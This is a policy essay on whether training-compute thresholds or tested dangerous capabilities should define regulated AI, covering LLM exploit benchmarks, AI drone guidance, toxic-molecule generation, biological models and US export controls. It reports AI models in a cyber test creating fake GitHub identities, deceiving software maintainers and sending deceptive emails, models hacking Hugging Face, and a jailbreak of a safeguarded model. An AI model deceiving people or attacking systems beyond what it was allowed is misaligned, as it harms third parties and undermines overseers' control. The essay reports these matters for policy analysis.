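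These scores may overstate the models' ability. The flaws were public, so the models may have seen them in training, and an AI system had already found them. The models did far worse on code in C, the language of most operating systems. The median model found 31% of the flaws in C, compared with 81% in JavaScript. Simecek and colleagues did not measure false alarms, though the models reported three or four separate problems for every known flaw they found. Running four scans instead of one found 12 to 20 more flaws. Twelve scans split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four scans by the best model found 65 for $128.

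Attackers do not always have to search for flaws, because a software company that publishes a fix also shows everyone where the flaw was. Many users install fixes late, and an attacker who can turn the published fix into a working attack can strike them in the meantime. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that work. Small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family received the source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to create a file that crashed the flawed program but not the fixed one. Each model tried each of ten such tasks three times, running on a single graphics card without internet access. The table shows five of the twelve set-ups.

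| Qwen model | Size of the weights | Successes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 14 |
| 3.5, 9 billion | 18 GB | 12 |
| 3.5, 27 billion | 54 GB | 18 |
| 3.5, 27 billion, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 14 GB | 19 |
| 3.8, 27 billion | 54 GB | 21 |

Every model solved most of the six easier tasks, but solving the harder ones took a model with 27 billion parameters. With 30 runs each, a difference of one or two successes is not meaningful. Compressing models to about a quarter of their file size did not visibly reduce performance, so a test based on file size would be easy to defeat. An early study that García-Carrasco and colleagues cite found that no open model could exploit any of the recently published flaws it tested, though GPT-4 exploited most of them.

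Even if the 27-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 trillion tokens, a generous guess, the formula for training compute gives 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold and about a fifteenth of the American one. But a crash is only the first step towards an attack. Turning it into control of the computer is usually much harder, and no small model did that in these experiments. In almost every run, including the failures, the models named the right function and fault, but they often could not build a file that triggered the fault.

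Two other results concern open models, which are not necessarily small. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that publicly available models made progress on several of the flaws Mythos found. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on one type of website flaw, which lets one user open another's records. Mythos came 15th of 17 at finding known cases, behind an open model that cost $4.29 a run. Semgrep warns that it graded Mythos by a different method and that Mythos was looking for many other types of flaw at the same time.

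Cheap models also produce more false leads, which somebody has to check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) therefore argues that a fair comparison should use the cost of the whole process at a fixed quality. Checking is more work for defenders, since an engineer must read each report before changing the software. An attacker can often try each lead automatically on a private copy of the program and discard the failures.

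The tests show only that models far below any threshold can recognise many flaws once somebody has narrowed the search, and can reproduce some from a description. Stronger models are still better at searching a large, well-defended program and building a complete attack.

### How long do the largest models stay ahead?

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this, since Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes compute only as a first filter. New abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, even if models trained with less acquire them later. A threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous ability gives officials early warning and time to test it and repair vulnerable software.

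The amount of warning then matters, and it depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) gives the same range as a rule of thumb among physicists. The gap can be much smaller on particular skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own August 2025 test of practical biological knowledge, in which the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. Gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion at a time.

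In cybersecurity, the lead lasted about five months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete attacks without human help, which Mythos Preview could already do in April (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's AI testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The House committees concluded that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in this field.

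These figures compare open models with closed ones, not small models with large ones, and an open model may also have taken a lot of compute to train. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, it falls by only about a third in five months. A compute threshold might therefore still cover the first few models with a new ability, but it becomes much less useful over the following years, when small companies can train one too. Five months is enough time to fix the most important software, but far too little to negotiate a treaty or even pass most laws.

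### Harmless models above the line

A compute threshold also covers models that pose little danger. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. A company might use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that only generates video, or a language model trained without the most dangerous chemistry and biology data. Another might waste half of its 10²⁶ operations on a poor training method. All of these models would have the same compute count as an efficiently trained model with strong attack skills.

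Such cases were rare while few models were near the compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10²⁶. These cases become more common as training runs grow and ordinary products pass a fixed threshold.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a critic's essay in Hyperdimensional, adds that thresholds reward developers for using less compute, which they already want to do because compute is expensive. The extra incentive is probably small if crossing the threshold only means filing a report, since training with 10²⁶ operations already costs over $100 million. It would be larger if crossing the threshold meant a ban, and developers would then put more effort into the methods that make compute a poor guide to dangerous ability.

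Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds mainly because they spare university groups and small firms the burden of regulation. This is a good reason to exempt them from costly general duties, but it doesn't show that their models are safe. A cheap check for a specific danger, such as the ability to write working exploits, might be worth applying to some of those models.

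## Small specialised models that can serve as weapons

Compute thresholds work worst for models that do only one job. Training a general-purpose language model takes an enormous amount of computation because it has to learn something about nearly every subject people write about. A network trained only to keep a truck centred in a camera's view needs very little, yet it can steer a bomb into the truck. Models that design proteins and drug molecules are often larger, but even the leading ones of 2024 and 2025 took less computation to train than the EU's threshold for the most advanced general-purpose AI.

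### What the software on a drone does

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are quadcopters that a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails near the target because portable jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian operators, officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The operators said that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time.

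Software can take over two parts of the pilot's work. Target recognition searches the video for objects, labels each one (a tank, a truck, a person) and follows it from frame to frame. Terminal guidance steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has chosen a target. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target's movement, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The drone no longer needs its radio link, so a jammer near the target does not stop it.

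Bondar reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs about seven drones per hit at a 15% success rate and about 1.3 at 75%. If a drone costs $400 and the guidance module adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $2,700 to about $670. The percentages come from people who make or use the drones, and a drone that hits a tank may still miss its weak points. But even if guidance raised the success rate only to 45%, the cost per hit would fall by more than half.

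Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in 2024, when they made up 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules, according to the drone website DroneXL (2026).

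The module costs $50 to $100. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) lists a complete drone with the module at 18,500 hryvnias, less than $500. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes another AI-guided drone in the same price range, which reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away.

Most of these drones still rely on a person to choose the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, lists terminal guidance among the specific tasks that need little processing power or memory. Full autonomy needs more of both, and DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) attributes its absence to small computers not yet being powerful enough. A drone that chose its own targets would therefore need a better chip, but its network could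 still be tiny compared with a language model.

### How far below the thresholds

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) estimates that the Ukrainian models have millions of parameters, making them about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. The Ukrainian models run on boards such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which has roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip.

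Civilian detectors of the same size give a good idea of the training compute. The formula for language models does not fit, because a vision network applies the same parameters many times across each picture. A typical detector with about 10 million parameters needs around 3 × 10¹⁰ operations to process one picture, and training takes about three times as many. Suppose the developer has 100,000 pictures and goes through the whole set 300 times:

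3 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 100,000 × 300 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is nearly four million times less than the EU threshold of 10²⁵. One leading data-centre chip could do the training in about two hours, for a few dollars. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the training compute is still more than 30,000 times below the threshold.

Small models run on cheap hardware, and they can also be more accurate than broader ones. Avengers, a team that analyses drone footage for Ukraine's defence ministry, found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive model. A developer who spent more on a broader model for this task might end up with a worse weapon.

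### What separates a drone's network from a civilian one

Much of this software was first developed for civilian use. The American company Skydio developed object tracking in 2014 so that consumer drones could film athletes, and later adapted it for military reconnaissance. Ukrainian engineers reuse open-source vision models, and at least one firm builds on ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. Respeecher, a start-up that had produced artificial voices for Hollywood, helped build a network of microphones that recognises drones and cruise missiles by their sound. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in modern AI.

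The main difference between a military target-recognition model and a civilian one is often the training images. Gupta and Reddie describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Few civilians need such a detector. An inspector who had only the weights could run the model on pictures of warships and see what it marked.

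Many military detectors also recognise ordinary things. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells one that recognises not only tanks and artillery but people, cars, minivans and trucks, which driver-assistance cameras also have to recognise.

Labelling images takes far more effort than the computation does. In 2022 no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, and Ukraine's defence ministry had too few staff to label the images, so volunteers and private companies helped. The ministry now lets vetted developers train models on parts of its collection without taking the data away. This protects Ukraine's lead, but it would not stop a determined developer elsewhere, since ZIR trained its detector on publicly available data.

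Gupta and Reddie would not count a crop-monitoring model as a weapon if it needed substantial retraining or redesign before it could identify military targets. This sensibly spares farmers from regulation, but retraining a small detector takes only a few dollars' worth of computation once somebody has images of the targets. The test would therefore have to account for how hard those images are to get.

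Training images are much less useful for classifying terminal guidance software. The software follows whatever part of the picture the pilot selects, so its developers may not have needed any pictures of tanks to train it. Similar software can keep a skier in frame, and the difference between the two is what they are attached to.

The guidance module on its own is harder to classify than an armed drone, because a customs officer who opened a box of modules would find cameras and small computers. Ukrainian firms sell the modules separately. Each is about the size of a bar of soap and fits many kinds of drone.

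### Toxic molecules from drug-discovery software

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes the best-known demonstration with a chemical design model. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked on drug discovery at a small American company, used software that normally proposes molecules that might treat a disease and rejects those it predicts to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours on the company's own server, it generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold, including known nerve agents and molecules that seemed to be new.

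The work required little computation. If the server performed 10¹⁴ operations per second, it performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ in six hours, close to the estimate for training the drone's detector. The researchers did not have to build a separate weapons model, because they changed what a medical one searched for. A rule that classified models by their original purpose would have treated this one as harmless.

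The result is weaker evidence of how easily somebody could make a chemical weapon. The researchers made none of the molecules, the toxicity scores are predictions that may be wrong, and some of the molecules may be unstable or impossible to make. An attacker would also need a laboratory, skill and ingredients, some of which governments monitor. Known nerve agents are already deadly enough, so a long list of new ones removes few of an attacker's obstacles. As Gupta and Reddie point out, new molecules could escape watchlists that name particular substances. They would still be subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose.

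### Protein and genome models

Biological sequence models borrow their design from language models. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that their tokens are amino acids, the units that make up proteins, or nucleotides, the letters of DNA. In training, the model guesses missing or next tokens in natural sequences. One collection, UniRef, has hundreds of millions of protein sequences. A model that guesses well has learned some of the patterns that working proteins share, so scientists can use it to predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new protein. Any fluent reader can check a language model's grammar, but the rules of biological sequences are largely unknown, so someone usually has to make and test a proposed protein to find out whether the model was right.

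*ViroBench* (2026) lists versions of Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California, with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained the 7-billion-parameter version on about 2.4 trillion letters of DNA and the 40-billion-parameter version on about 9.3 trillion. The training compute figures below come from the same formula as for language models, except the figure for ESM3, whose developer published a total.

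| Model | Parameters | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, a protein model, in a mid-sized version | 3 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Evo 2, middle version | 7 billion | 10²³ |
| ESM3, a protein model | 98 billion | 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ |

President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, without giving a reason. A model that learns only biology needs less computation to become skilled at it, but the biological threshold was also stricter. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it, using about 6 × 10²³ operations, while no known model had reached the general threshold. Setting a threshold below existing models makes sense if officials thought some of them already needed monitoring.

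A compute threshold for biology still depends on larger models being more capable, and the evidence for that is mixed. *GENERator* (2025), a paper on another genome model, cites benchmark results in which biological models show no consistent improvement with scale. Much natural genetic variation has no effect, so a bigger model may just learn more noise. By contrast, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports steady gains with size in models of the ESM-2 design, trained at between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Size may therefore be a useful guide to capability within one family of models but a poor way to compare different families.

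RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one, instead looked at what each tool does, rating 57 leading biological AI tools for their potential for misuse. They marked 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for further assessment case by case. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a dangerous virus evade immunity. About half received neither rating, so even a list of the most advanced biological models would include many that need no special control. RAND's observatory, a 2026 project, is meant to replace such one-off ratings with measures that are updated as the field develops.

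These ratings rely partly on judgement, because direct tests can themselves be dangerous. Testers can ask a language model for known information and see whether it answers, but to find out whether a biological tool can design a more harmful virus, they might have to make the virus. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* rejects such tests as probably too dangerous and too costly, and suggests governments start with regular reviews of the published evidence.

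### Training data as the dividing line

A biological model's abilities depend heavily on the data it learned from, so some researchers want to control the data instead of the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each kind would probably help a model do something dangerous. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The higher levels mostly cover experimental results linking changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour, and level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural ones.

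For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing centre and receive only results the centre had checked. The centre could refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the data. Health researchers in England already work with patient records in a similar way, though not for large AI training runs. The proposal focuses on newly created data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework.

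Controls on pathogen data could also slow the response to an epidemic, a problem a University of Virginia researcher raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should work once an outbreak is obvious, but scientists most need to share data in the first weeks, when officials may not yet agree that there is one.

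Some developers voluntarily leave hazardous data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and the open version of ESM3 was trained on a dataset that lacked many viral proteins. Both models performed poorly on tests involving such viruses, but neither result shows how long the protection lasts once anyone can download and alter the model.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the effect of excluding viral data by training matching models with and without it. The exclusion barely affected performance on other proteins, but it hurt performance on viral ones, and more so as the models grew. When scaled up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as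 much in viral ones. So a developer can remove much of a model's ability with viruses and keep most of its value for medicine.

Further training on the excluded data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. This took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.5% of the computation used in the original training. That is far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models and the 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. The cost rose with model size, but if it kept rising roughly in proportion, it would reach tens of thousands of dollars only for a model hundreds of times larger. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that excluding data is not enough on its own.

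These experiments measured how well models predict properties of viral proteins, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm, and no accepted test connects the two. They also assumed that the user already had the missing data, though for proteins most of it is public. A list of a model's training data is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether its weights are safe to publish, because someone else can add the missing data later.

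Controlling access to new data looks more promising. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, models needed data from a family of viruses to model that family well, and learned little from data on other families. If this holds for more advanced models, withholding a small amount of hazardous data could limit what every later model can do, including fine-tuned ones. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it may not hold, because some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, without the experimental results that the upper levels are meant to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels would need revision if models generalise well from sequence data.

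### The argument of *The LLM Mirage*

Gupta and Reddie use the small drone models as evidence against American AI policy as a whole. They say the government first treated compute as a bottleneck for advanced research and gradually came to treat it as a measure of weapons risk, because officials could count chips and operations more easily than they could measure intentions or effects. Biden's order cited biological, chemical and cyber threats, but it required companies to report models based on how they were trained rather than what they could do.

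Critics of compute-based controls see two problems. Hostile states can build targeting systems, drones and cyber tools on hardware that the controls do not cover. Because no law specifies which harm a threshold is meant to prevent, a government can also change the threshold without showing that the harm has become less likely. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on American companies and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue.

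Gupta and Reddie define weaponised AI by its use and effects. A system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it is immediately capable of causing such harm, whatever its developer intended. They include systems that give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict or greatly reduce the skill, time or resources an attack requires. This covers the drone network and could cover a small biological model. It could also cover a good route planner, since they count logistics among the possible sources of asymmetric advantage. A definition that wide might suit a military planner but would be hard to use in a licensing law.

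The drone evidence shows that compute is a bad way to define an AI weapon, but it does not show that compute thresholds fail at their stated task. The thresholds were meant to find general-purpose models that might help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, not $100 guidance modules. The small biological tools are better evidence against the thresholds, because they concern a danger that the order named. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute has some relevance, and would keep thresholds that officials update based on tests of dangerous abilities.

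### Who gains most from each kind of model

Defenders of a focus on large models can reply that specialised tools mostly help existing specialists. A Lawfare discussion of biological AI distinguishes helping novices do what experts can already do from letting experts do what nobody could do before. A protein model returns a sequence or a score, and its user has to know what to ask, whether the answer is plausible and how to make the protein. A general-purpose model can explain each of these in plain language and answer follow-up questions.

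The number of possible users matters because very few people want to cause mass harm. If 1,000 people have the training to use a certain design tool, and one person in 100,000 is dangerous, the expected number of dangerous users is 0.01. If a general-purpose model makes the same tool usable by 100,000 people, that number rises to 1. These figures are invented, and running a tool is only one step towards a weapon, but the example shows why a large model that adds no new scientific ability might increase the danger more than a better specialised tool would.

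The evidence that general-purpose models help in this way has changed. In 2024 RAND reported that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. RAND was more worried in a report of August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) says that AI is widening the range of people who might be able to make a biological weapon, from individuals to groups with state support, but the RAND report's lead author said that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. The RAND report also recommends protecting biological tools and datasets, so RAND does not treat the large models as the whole problem.

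Drones are a clear exception to the claim that specialised tools help only specialists. Flying an attack drone by hand used to take long practice. According to Bondar, soldiers can now learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The guidance module replaces the pilot's skill, whereas a protein model still needs a skilled user. A small model can therefore enable many more people to use a weapon, and regulators cannot tell this from its size or training compute.

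In biology, general-purpose models can also supply the skill that specialised tools require. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that agents combined with biological tools may have abilities that do not show up when evaluators examine either one alone. An agent could choose a tool, run it, interpret the output and try again for a user who understands none of those steps. Regulators who apply a threshold to one model at a time might clear the design tool because it is small and the agent because it has little biological skill of its own. Evaluators would find the danger only by testing the agent together with the tools its users can get.

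## Tested dangerous capability as the dividing line

A capability criterion applies to a system based on what testers have shown it can do, regardless of how developers built it. An agent that can break into a company's network without help falls under the rule whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations to train.

A rule based on tested capability has to specify a harmful task, a test that stands in for it, the test conditions (which tools the model gets, how many attempts, whether its safeguards are on) and the score at which the rule applies. Changing any of these can change whether the rule covers a model, even if the model's weights stay the same. European officials can already use test results to designate a model below their compute threshold, and China's draft export rules refer to a global ranking. The United States went further in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a threshold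 based on cyber capability alone.

### How testers measure a dangerous ability

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when somebody tries hard to make it succeed. To test cyber attack skills, testers usually give the model a command line, some hacking tools and a token limit, and let it work unaided. The simplest tasks come from hacking competitions. The tester hides a secret string on a deliberately flawed computer, and the model passes if it returns the string, so a program can grade thousands of attempts. Harder tasks require a working exploit for a flaw in real software. The hardest take place on a cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to find a way in, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches protected data.

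Testers normally switch off the model's safeguards or use a version that does not refuse requests. Otherwise a refusal would look like an inability.

Testers can't let volunteers build a biological or chemical weapon, so they measure how much a model helps with parts of the work. They ask the model about laboratory problems that textbooks don't cover, or they run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its model Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and the others scored 25%. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan would still have much more to do to acquire a weapon.

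### From scores to company thresholds

The leading developers use such results to make decisions under safety frameworks they write themselves. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A "Critical" model could build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

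Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed the main weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its critical levels, which gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level.

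None of these definitions specifies a test score, so staff have to judge which results amount to "significant help", and they often cannot tell. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the line, though it had not shown that the model had done so. OpenAI used similar reasoning in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In practice, developers often draw the line where they stop being confident that a model is safe. This is prudent, but it depends on the judgement of a company with a product to sell. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks but lets them choose the thresholds.

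### What the strongest models have done in cyber tests

The results that alarmed Washington came from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had it write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

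| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Average steps completed on the range, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks on the range | none | 3 in 10 attempts |

The Firefox result is more striking because Opus 4.6 could find the flaws but hardly ever exploit them. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts are too few to tell which model was better. The range simulated a network with no staff defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but left open how it would do against good defences.

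In July, the institute tested the next generation of models, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with important cyber safeguards off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). They created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, tricked real software maintainers and sent deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, but all 19 came from a few connected behaviours, so the count is a poor measure of which model is more dangerous.

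Developers had similar accidents. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then disclosed three breaches by its own models. Some researchers had already rejected direct tests of biological tools as too dangerous. Cyber tests now carry some of that danger too, unless testers can reliably isolate the model from outside systems.

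### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, would decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify a compute figure, parameter count or score.

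Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress.

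According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The classified test does not cover biology or chemistry, so it would miss the design model among the four test cases.

### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)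 says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the legal grounds. Lutnick relied first on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department does this through a private notice called an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment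 to China.

Using such a letter against an AI model was new in several ways. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule applied to weights. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had held that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote use. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

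Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. These partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

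According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices had meanwhile also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, the first time Washington had sought to restrict an American model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June and made the model generally available on 9 July.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

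Both sides agree that the trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic export controls chill U.S. AI industry* (2026) describes the reported concern as access to Mythos 5 and China's possible use of it, while Anthropic describes a jailbreak of Fable 5. The two descriptions may be compatible, since anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would be using the same underlying model as Mythos.

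Anthropic's first statement described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were few, minor and already known. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company gave the same tasks to eight weaker models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one.

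The administration has said much less. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust. Bove cites a report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On this account, the dispute was partly about the company's conduct, which a capability test would not measure.

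Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and chose the comparison. Still, the comparison is specific, and the government has published no evidence against it. If the comparison is right, the demonstration revealed no ability that the public lacked, and a rule that treated equally capable models alike would have restricted at least eight others. The comparison does not show the full extent of what the jailbreak could have unlocked. Anthropic says it found no sign of Mythos-level skills and that government testers judged the safeguards extremely strong, but the company is outsiders' only source for both claims.

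### The framework since August

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it, although the order requires secrecy only for the tests. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as such a risk. Officials from several agencies would carry out the reviews, and during the 30 days the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model.

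The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The White House does not appear to have released it since.

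Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after the government took a competitor's product off the market, and waited for approval before going further. Critics on the right agree, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text contradicts this description, but the sequence of events supports it. A company that refuses a review can't be sure it won't receive an export letter.

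### Attack and defence need the same skill

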